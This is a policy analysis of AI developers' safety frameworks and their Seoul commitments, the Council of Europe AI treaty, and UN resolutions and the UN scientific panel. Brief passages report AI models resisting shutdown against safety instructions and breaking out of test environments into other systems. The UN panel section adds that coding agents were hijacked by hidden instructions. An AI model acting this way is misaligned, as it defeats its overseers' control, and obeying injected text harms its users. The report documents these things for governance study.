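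*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate domestic pledge to test models before release and throughout their use. The paper cites a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results, so the domestic pledge has not made up for the missing frameworks, at least in public.

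The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, judged that ten of the original 16 signatories had not fully kept their promise by the deadline. Meta was one of the ten, even though it had published a framework. The Midas Project gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows that only nine of the 12 frameworks contained thresholds for dangerous capabilities, although paragraph II requires thresholds of some kind. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six companies covered both: Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Naver and xAI set conditions only for deployment, so their frameworks would have let them keep training a model they considered too dangerous to release. This gap matters now that models have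 broken into other organisations' systems from test environments.

### Scores for the written frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Stelling, Murray and colleagues did the scoring for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

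Stelling and colleagues also calculated that an imaginary company matching the best practice among the 12 companies on every criterion would score 54 percent. A typical company could therefore triple its score by copying existing practices, but it would still be far from the standard they drew from older industries.

One criterion is whether a company has an executive dedicated to managing risk. Anthropic received 75 percent because it described such a post in detail. Cohere, G42 and Microsoft each received 25 percent for mentioning a related role without describing it fully, and the other eight companies received zero. The median score is zero and the average is 12.5 percent. The imaginary company gets 75 percent, the same as Anthropic.

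Such an executive can have considerable influence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models and receives reports from staff who believe that the company has broken its policy. But a rival could easily raise its score by copying the job description, even if its officer never blocked a release. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and that a company's practice may differ from its documents.

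All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. They used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so most of their thresholds fail the Seoul text's requirement that a breach be assessable. Most also scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks. Seven had no role for internal auditors.

The study assumes that AI developers should offer the same assurance as a nuclear operator or an airline. Those industries learned from decades of accidents, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI. Perhaps nobody can yet say how likely a model is to deceive its developer, so a demand for a precise limit may be premature. But the field's youth doesn't excuse a lack of auditors and risk officers, which other companies have long had. The typical company was also furthest behind its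 peers on governance, with a median score of 20 percent against 75 percent for the best practices combined.

### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (summer 2026) assesses what companies do as well as their safety frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gathered evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June from company documents, press reports, test results and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks. Not every expert graded every area, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across the areas.

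| Company | Overall grade and score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety framework | Signed in Seoul or later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- (0.88) | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No |
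| Mistral AI | F (0.33) | F | Yes |

(The institute's text also gives OpenAI a C+, but the score of 2.28 is just below the boundary for that grade.)

Some of the experts' comments apply directly to the Seoul text. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without the agreement of top executives. xAI has thresholds but lacks the procedure that paragraph IV requires to connect a breach to a decision about release. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. The Seoul commitments do not define "deploying", so OpenAI could argue that paragraph I allowed this.

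The institute assumes that companies' official reports are truthful, because it cannot verify them. As with the White House scores, a company's silence can be mistaken for inaction, which may partly explain the low grades of the four companies that did not answer the survey. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed.

The grades also depend on the choice of experts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of them, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share the institute's concern about catastrophic risk. A different panel might have graded preparations for a loss of human control less harshly; no company received more than a D+ in that area. But it would probably have ranked the companies in much the same order, since those at the bottom had published so little.

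Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. It argued that customers who download a model can add controls that suit their own use and outsiders can examine it, whereas a few closed companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. Outside scrutiny is an advantage of open models. But a customer's controls do not stop a criminal from using the same model without them, and Mistral cannot recall a model after release. This makes its decision before release more important, and in Seoul it promised to publish how it would make that decision.

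### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

Google has faced the best-known accusation of breaking the Seoul commitments. On 25 March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. Google called the release experimental, although the public could already use the model. It published a short card about three weeks later, which critics said contained little about safety, and a fuller version at the end of April.

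In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of violating its commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that its models go through rigorous safety checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers. TIME reported that Google gave the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model.

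The lawmakers complained mainly about disclosure, which falls under paragraphs VII and VIII. The companies had also affirmed in Seoul that they would publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations. Google's answer was mostly about testing, which falls under paragraph I. A company can test a model thoroughly without telling the public much about it, so Google's answer could be true and still not address the complaint.

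Google has a defence if the commitments are read literally. Paragraph VII sets no date, and paragraph VIII requires a company only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved. Even the British institute's late access may have been permissible, since companies need to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

The purpose of the paragraphs weakens the defence. Paragraph VII allows a company to withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, but Google published much of the missing information within five weeks, so neither exception explains the delay. The text does not exempt experimental releases either. People were using the model during those weeks, and outsiders had no way to check whether Google had assessed it properly. Google broke the spirit of paragraph VII, but the paragraph's wording is too loose to prove a breach. If it had required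 companies to publish the model card on the day the public gets access, the delay would have been a clear breach.

### Changes to the frameworks

A company can also keep its framework but change its requirements. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed promises to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger threshold. OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions. Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and one expert concluded that Meta had "backslid" as well. These four were among the six companies whose frameworks in 2025 included conditions for halting both development and deployment.

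Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions that seven companies made to their frameworks, and recorded whether each was strengthened, weakened or removed. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments, which this figure excludes.

The Seoul signatories promised to be open about such changes. Zhu therefore asked whether someone reading only the company's own account of a revision, such as a list of changes or an announcement, would learn of each change. In 64 percent of cases, the account did not identify the commitment and the direction of the change. In 30 percent, it did not even mention that kind of commitment. Companies left out 70 percent of weakened commitments and 52 percent of strengthened ones. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

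A small edit to one of Google DeepMind's thresholds left outsiders with nothing to measure progress against. The threshold concerned models that speed up AI research. It originally referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", so an outsider could have tried to work out whether progress had doubled. The revised version mentions only "historical rates", although Google DeepMind's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

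Zhu's numbers are less certain than his examples. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the classification, including for Anthropic's own policy, and no other person independently checked Zhu's decisions. Two other Claude models classified a sample of 50 commitments and rated 77 and 78 percent as weakened, compared with 85 percent in Zhu's version. The direction of the finding therefore seems fairly reliable, but models from one company may make the same errors.

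### Anthropic's new policy on pausing

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

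The policy affected what Anthropic built. The company developed classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers, to meet its standard for models that might help people with modest skills make chemical or biological weapons. It activated this standard in May 2025 with the launch of Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the standard's capability threshold. That month, it also narrowed the accompanying security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

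Anthropic had made a similar choice after a smaller failure. In 2024, under little outside pressure, it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the deadline to six months, saying the shorter interval led to rushed work.

The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One of the industry recommendations is that developers make a strong argument, at each level of capability, that a model will not contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic aspires to follow the industry recommendations but "cannot commit to following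 them unilaterally".

It still promises to delay in two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.
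- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained that risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

These conditions are hard to meet, because a single close competitor releases Anthropic from the first promise and a single careless one releases it from the second. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether it has such competitors.

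Other parts of the policy do not depend on what competitors do. Anthropic will maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Every three to six months, it will publish a risk report that explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. The policy requires outside review of a report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed significant material from the public version. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who oversee the company's mission, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

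### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. It says that if it paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would be unable to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

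Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the policy. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. One company alone might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed at higher levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic could have redefined those safeguards to make them easy to achieve, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

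That last point counts in Anthropic's favour, because it openly announced that it was giving up a promise it could have quietly weakened. But the announcement was incomplete. By Zhu's count, the revision made 86 material changes, 27 of which Anthropic did not identify even in general terms. One of those 27 removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI developers worthless. METR's policy director, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, worried about a "frog-boiling effect". With a fixed threshold, a company has to make a visible decision when a model crosses it. Without a threshold, each new model may look only slightly riskier than the last, and the company may never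 reach a point where it must stop. One of the Future of Life Institute's experts thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic's argument about competitors has some merit, since a pause by one company does not stop the others. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. If a company can withdraw the promise as that time approaches, other developers and governments have little reason to rely on the next one. Anthropic could have kept the promise for a limited period, such as three months, to give governments time to respond without permanently giving up its competitive position.

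In April 2026, version 3.1 of the policy clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). This freedom was never in doubt, and the clarification commits the company to nothing. By November the policy had reached version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

### Whether paragraph IV survives

Suppose Anthropic trains a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and it cannot make a strong argument that the model is safe. A competitor with poor safeguards is two months behind. Anthropic would have had to stop under its old policy, but under the new one it writes a risk report, in which it may argue that its model adds little to the danger that the competitor creates anyway. If that argument plays a major role, the board, the trustees, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must all approve the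 report before Anthropic can go ahead.

Under paragraph IV, a company that cannot keep risk below its threshold promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", even if its competitors are careless. Anthropic's policy no longer carries out this commitment, because it now permits what the paragraph forbids, except in the two situations where Anthropic still promises to delay.

The Seoul text lets companies change how they meet the commitments if they explain why. Anthropic could point out that it explained its change, but the clause does not let companies drop a commitment. If it did, the eight paragraphs would not commit them to anything.

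A better defence relies on the definition of a threshold, which may take account of safeguards, the setting in which people use a model and "other relevant risk factors". A company could define its threshold by how much danger its model adds to that from competitors' models. It would then never cross the threshold as long as a competitor was equally reckless, and could comply with the letter of paragraph IV while the total danger grew. Anthropic has not relied on such a definition. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the danger from other companies' models.

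Anthropic's revised policy permits a breach but is not itself one. When Anthropic changed the policy, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers moved ahead, had not yet arisen. Outsiders may find it hard to tell if it does, because the company itself decides whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate. Nobody is responsible for ruling on whether a revised framework still satisfies paragraph IV, so Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta can each decide for themselves.

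## The Council of Europe treaty on AI

The Council of Europe's treaty, a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, would bind the states that ratify it, whereas no court or regulator can enforce the commitments companies signed in Seoul. The Council describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Work on it began in 2019. The Council's member states negotiated the text with the European Union and 11 other states, including Canada, Japan and the United States, and 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry took part. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, and the first signatories signed it in Vilnius on 5 September.

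### A human-rights treaty that touches on safety

The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) covers AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, from design to retirement. It sets no thresholds for dangerous capabilities and does not contain the word "safety". In an earlier draft, one option for the preamble mentioned "technical robustness and safety", but the final preamble refers only to "trustworthiness". Many safety failures still fall within the treaty's scope. A diagnostic tool that misses heart attacks endangers the right to life, and a face-recognition error can put an innocent person in jail.

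States have wide freedom in how they carry out their duties under the treaty. Most articles require them to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state can comply by passing a new law or by keeping an old one that already meets the requirement. In the treaty's explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) adds that guidance, industry agreements and other measures without legal force may also count. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but a government that wants to do little will probably cite it to justify relying on such measures.

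One stricter duty requires states to bring their domestic law into line with their human-rights obligations. The explanatory report classes this as an obligation of result. But the drafters did not intend to create new human rights, so each state already had to achieve this result under the human-rights treaties it had joined.

### Reliability and safe innovation

Article 12 requires each party to take, "as appropriate, measures to promote the reliability" of AI systems and trust in their outputs. These measures "could include" requirements on quality and security. The treaty does not define reliability, set a maximum error rate, or oblige states to impose anything on developers, so a government could pay for some research on software testing and argue that it had complied.

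Promoting trust alongside reliability is also risky, because a state could raise trust through advertising without making the systems any less faulty. The more carefully worded explanatory report refers to "justified" trust and lists what measures should address, including robustness, safety, accuracy, data quality and cybersecurity. It recommends technical standards and schemes for checking compliance with them. It also suggests giving people clear information about whether developers have followed the requirements in practice, which company reports on voluntary commitments have rarely provided.

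Article 13, on safe innovation, is weaker still. Each party "is called upon to enable, as appropriate," controlled environments, often called regulatory sandboxes, in which developers can test systems under official supervision. A state that never set one up would therefore be unlikely to breach the article. In a sandbox, a company might run a tool for assessing benefit claims on 200 real cases while caseworkers make the decisions and a regulator checks for wrongful refusals. The drafters argued that developers can deal with some risks only at the design stage, and that working closely with regulators particularly helps small companies.

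### Risk management, remedies and oversight

Article 16 is the treaty's main safety provision. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of how severe and likely a harm is, apply throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. They must also require testing before first use and after significant changes, but only "where appropriate". According to the explanatory report, testing may include giving independent auditors access to parts of a system.

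The state decides who assesses AI and which uses need assessment. It can sort uses into risk categories itself, make companies assess their own products, or require assessments only for selected uses, such as policing and credit. It can also require less of firms with little capacity. Each party must consider whether any uses need a ban or a moratorium, but it decides which uses are incompatible with human rights, and it may choose a milder measure even for those. After studying live face recognition, one party could ban it and another could expand it, and both might have complied with the treaty.

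Under Articles 14 and 15, if an AI system can significantly affect human rights, the state must ensure that relevant information about it is documented and given to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected. This information must be enough for them to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed", and they must have an effective way to complain to an authority. The explanatory report gives human review, before or after a decision, as an example of a further safeguard. States must also seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

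Each state decides what "significantly" and "substantially" mean, and could interpret these words so narrowly that the articles protect few people. If a state held that a ranking merely assists a recruiter, a rejected applicant could not use Article 14 to demand information about the ranking. The general duty to provide remedies also goes only as far as the state's other international obligations require.

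Article 26 of the treaty requires each party to have at least one body that oversees compliance independently and impartially, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. A state can assign this to an existing data-protection or equality authority, or to a unit inside a government department if the unit is separate enough from the officials it oversees. The treaty does not list the necessary powers, so an oversight body might be able to fine companies in one country but only write to them in another.

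### The choice in Article 3

Each party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, Article 3 requires each party to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. A party can apply the duties in Chapters II to VI to private companies, including the duties on reliability, risk management and remedies, or it can take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary, according to the explanatory report. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change that choice at any time. The drafters expected that states choosing other measures would develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolved.

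Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the entry in the Dutch government's treaty register, reproduces three declarations. Norway's is a single sentence that applies the treaty's duties to private companies. The EU also chose to apply them to private companies when it ratified in May 2026, and specified that it would do so mainly through its existing AI Act. The EU's declaration covers companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU, so it does not seem to cover a European firm that builds a system only for customers elsewhere.

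Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed in May 2025. Its declaration repeats the treaty's wording and names no law, authority or deadline, so another government could not use it to show that Ukraine had done too little. Ukraine also excluded the territory under Russian occupation, where it cannot enforce its laws. The other 18 signatories, including the United Kingdom and the United States, have no declaration in the register but can still make one when they ratify.

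### One hiring tool in two countries

Suppose the treaty is in force and two countries, Northland and Southland, have ratified it. Northland made the same declaration as Norway, and Southland made the same declaration as Ukraine. Both countries prohibit sex discrimination in hiring, and neither has a law on AI. A private firm sells a hiring tool to a supermarket chain with shops in both countries.

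In each country, the tool ranks 2,000 applicants and the chain interviews the top 400. The applicants include 300 people who have been out of work for more than a year, most of them women who were raising children. The tool selects nine of these 300 (3 percent) and 391 of the other 1,700 (23 percent). It learned from the chain's past hires, few of whom had been out of work that long.

Northland must show that its measures for private companies cover each relevant duty. If it requires testing before first use, the firm or the chain should discover the difference between 3 and 23 percent before anyone loses an interview. If Northland accepts that the ranking substantially informed the decision to reject a mother, she must be able to get enough information to contest that decision and must have an authority to complain to. Northland might try to meet some of these duties with guidance alone,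 but it would struggle to argue that guidance gives her an effective way to complain.

Southland must also address the risk, but it could do so by encouraging sellers of recruitment software to adopt a voluntary code. If the firm doesn't sign the code, it need not test the tool or explain the ranking. The rejected mother can still sue under the discrimination law, but she may not know that software ranked her, and she cannot find out how it treated the other 299.

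If a public hospital in Southland used the tool to hire nurses, Southland would have to apply the treaty's duties in full, just as Northland would. The applicants' protection would therefore depend on who was hiring, even though the software had the same fault.

The treaty might not help an applicant directly even in Northland. *No Swiss AI Act* (2025), by the law firm Bär & Karrer, explains that in Switzerland the treaty will not bind private parties or give anyone a legal claim by itself. If Northland is similar and fails to pass the necessary rules, the mother cannot sue the supermarket for breaking the treaty.

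### Assessing the tool with HUDERIA

Article 16 requires states to have risks assessed but supplies no method. The committee that drafted the treaty adopted one in November 2024, called HUDERIA, a name derived from "human rights, democracy and the rule of law impact assessment". It is guidance, so states and companies can use it, adapt it or ignore it. It has four main parts:

1. Analyse the context, meaning what the system is for, how its developers built it and where people will use it, and decide whether it needs a fuller assessment.
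2. Consult the people it may affect.
3. Assess each possible harm by how serious it is, how many people it affects, whether anyone can undo it, and how likely it is.
4. Plan how to prevent or reduce the harms and how to compensate people for those that remain.

The assessors should repeat the work when the system or its surroundings change.

For the hiring tool, the supermarket might consult parents' groups and a trade union, which would probably ask about career gaps straight away. A lost interview is less serious than a wrongful arrest, but the tool disadvantages 300 people in a single round. The supermarket cannot easily undo the harm once it has filled the jobs. The harm is also nearly certain, since the fault appears in the tool's results. The supermarket could ask the firm to remove career gaps from the ranking, test the tool again, and have a recruiter read a sample of the rejected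 applications.

HUDERIA makes it harder to overlook a group of people, but it does not define how much risk is too much. A company could follow all four parts, record that 3 percent was acceptable, and start using the tool. To prevent that, someone with the power to reject the company's conclusion would have to read the assessment.

### National security, defence and research

A party does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, whether a government agency or a private contractor carries them out. Those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. Ordinary police work remains covered unless national security is at stake. For example, a state can exempt an intelligence service's use of a face-recognition system to track foreign spies, but it must apply the treaty when city police use the same system to find shoplifters.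 The treaty does not create a court that could stop a government from applying the exemption too broadly.

The treaty does not cover national defence, so it places no duties on a state that uses AI to choose military targets. This exclusion comes from the Council of Europe's statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work.

The treaty exempts research and development until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exception for such testing matters more than it did in 2024, because models have since broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. If a model under test can reach real medical records, it can violate patients' privacy before it is released. Once a state learned of such a test, it would find it hard to argue that the test was exempt.

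### Monitoring by the parties

Within two years of joining, each party must report on what it has done. It must then report periodically, at intervals the treaty does not fix. The reports must cover private companies as well as public authorities, so a state in Ukraine's position would eventually have to describe its "other appropriate measures".

The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, which is made up of representatives of the same governments. The Conference will decide what a report must contain, under rules of procedure that the parties must adopt by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force. A single government could therefore hold out for weaker rules. The Conference has no fixed schedule of meetings, but the Council of Europe's secretary general must convene it if the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the parties asks.

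The Conference can hold public hearings, seek expert advice and make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the treaty. The recommendations are not binding, but according to the explanatory report, parties are expected to consider them in good faith. Parties that disagree about the treaty must seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The treaty does not provide for inspections or fines, and individuals cannot bring complaints to the Conference.

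States report on themselves, with some peer review, and much depends on the first set of reporting rules. If the Conference required each state to list the complaints its oversight body received and what happened to them, outsiders could compare countries. If it asked only for a description of national policy, the reports would probably resemble the readiness assessments that governments already write with UNESCO.

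### Status in December 2026

At the signing ceremony in 2024, the Council of Europe's secretary general, Marija Pejčinović Burić, said she hoped ratifications would follow "quickly", Eunews reported. The first came 20 months later, when the EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had consented on 11 March, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

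On 23 October 2026, the Dutch register showed 21 signatures and one ratification.

| Who could sign | Number | Signed | Ratified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council of Europe members outside the EU | 19 | 15 | 0 |
| EU member states, separately from the EU | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| European Union | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other states that took part in the negotiations | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 58 | 21 | 1 |

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification, the only one at that point, counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member.

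The treaty was not in force in early December 2026. After the fifth ratification, three months must pass, and the treaty then takes effect on the first day of the following month. Even if four more states had ratified it on 24 October, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

No state had ratified the treaty by 1 November 2025, though some websites state otherwise. An update dated August 2025 to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) reported that the treaty had enough ratifications, including those of the United Kingdom, France and Norway, and would enter into force on that date. The United Kingdom and Norway had only signed it, and France had not signed separately from the EU. A company that relied on the update might have believed that the treaty already bound its customers' governments.

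### The price of wide membership

The treaty's most obvious weakness is the choice in Article 3. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* pointed out that individual states determine how far companies must comply. Private companies build most AI systems, and in many countries they make most decisions about jobs, loans and insurance. A state that relies on voluntary measures can therefore leave much of the AI that people encounter outside the treaty's detailed duties. The treaty's enforcement is also weak, and the systematic review of treaties found that those outside trade and finance mostly fail without enforcement.

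A federal state can limit its duties further by reserving the right to bind only its central government in matters that its constituent states control. It then only has to recommend the treaty to those states. Any party can also leave with a little over three months' notice.

The negotiators accepted these weaknesses partly because they wanted many countries, with different legal systems, to join. A treaty that required something like the EU's AI Act would probably have kept out the United States, Canada and Japan, none of which had such a law when it signed. The preamble also provides for "further instruments" on specific issues, so states that want stricter rules could later negotiate a protocol, a separate treaty built on this one. Governments protected the ozone layer this way, with a 1985 convention that contained few specific duties and a protocol two years later that limited the damaging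 chemicals. A protocol on AI could, for example, require companies to test hiring tools, but it would bind only the states that ratified it.

Courts may also give the treaty more influence than its monitoring system does. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a legal article published by Cambridge University Press, argues that the treaty's principles can guide the development of human-rights standards. People in Council of Europe countries can already bring cases against their governments before the European Court of Human Rights. A judge there could use the treaty's principles of transparency or reliability when deciding whether a government had protected someone from a faulty AI system.

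The treaty's wide membership has so far brought signatures but few new obligations. Of the 11 states outside the Council of Europe that took part in the negotiations, five have signed and none has ratified. The United States, which was the strongest reason for a flexible text, has since opposed any mechanism for governing AI globally. The only party to ratify already had stricter rules of its own, so its ratification changed little for companies in Europe.

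Switzerland provides better evidence for the negotiators' case. Its government decided in February 2025 to ratify the treaty and change Swiss law where necessary, although it had rejected a Swiss version of the AI Act. The draft law will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a web page by the Swiss communications office (OFCOM). Switzerland might have written some of these rules anyway, but the draft's stated purpose is to carry out the treaty.

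The Swiss government had planned to have a draft ready for consultation by the end of 2026, but has now scheduled the consultation for spring 2027. It is also preparing non-binding measures. According to Swiss OFCOM, these may include industry solutions and agreements under which companies declare their own compliance.

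## The United Nations: resolutions, a scientific panel and a dialogue

The United Nations (UN) has 193 member states, including every country where a frontier developer is based. By comparison, only 57 states and the European Union could sign the Council of Europe's treaty when it opened, and Chinese developers cannot take part in the G7's reporting scheme. Since 2024 the UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote, has adopted three main texts on AI safety and governance.

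The Assembly can set the UN's budget, instruct its staff and create new UN bodies. However, its resolutions on a subject like AI are only recommendations to states, and it has no authority over companies.

### What the Assembly asked for

Mishra's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that the United States led the drafting of the first resolution and that more than 120 other states backed it. The Assembly adopted it without a vote in March 2024. It concerns "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024) defines as civilian systems that are, among other things, "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive" and respectful of human rights and privacy. The definition requires reliability but sets no limit on harm, so it gives "safe" no separate meaning.

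In its firmest sentence on safety, the Assembly calls on states and, "where applicable", others to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. This covers the use of a system but not its development or sale, and nobody has the job of deciding which risks are undue. It also encourages states to promote testing before deployment, and ways for users and outsiders to report faults, misuse and incidents. It asks companies to obey the laws that already apply to them and to follow the UN's principles on business and human rights. The resolution does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, although less than five months earlier, at Bletchley, 28 countries had warned of catastrophic harm.

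World leaders adopted the second text, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, in September 2024. They committed to promoting "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" of AI, and called on standards bodies to work together on AI standards that uphold safety and reliability. The Compact's most useful request to companies, in its chapter on online safety, is for technology firms to develop accountability frameworks that include "auditable public reports". An auditor needs evidence that can be checked, which the Hiroshima questionnaire does not require. But endorsing the Compact is voluntary for companies, and there is no penalty for those that endorse it and then publish nothing. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact* reports that the wording grew vaguer with successive drafts as diplomats sought consensus.

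The third text is resolution 79/325, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in August 2025 (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). It sets up the two bodies that leaders promised in the Compact, a scientific panel and an annual dialogue between governments. It places no new requirements on AI systems and limits both bodies to civilian AI.

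### The scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and the United States and China have two each. The UN General Assembly's rules require candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but the only jobs that disqualify a candidate are those at the UN. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

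In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that developers lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. There are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Agents are also easy to hijack. Attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 percent of attempts by hiding instructions in material the agents read.

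The panel also criticizes how developers and governments check AI. Companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own models, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The panel concludes that without independent assessment, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, including laws, standards and voluntary commitments, and found that they rarely measure real-world effects.

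Its clearest example of unreliable AI is machine translation of Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a sentence about intravenous insecticides, and translated "smallpox" as "syphilis".

The panel's confidence in each finding is hard to judge, because it describes the whole report as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. The UN's climate panel, by contrast, labels its main conclusions with ratings such as "high confidence". The AI panel is firm about what researchers have already observed and more cautious about the future, writing that the gap between AI's capabilities and the management of its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It says it cannot draw confident conclusions on some subjects, including how much AI raises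 the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic and whether governance instruments work.

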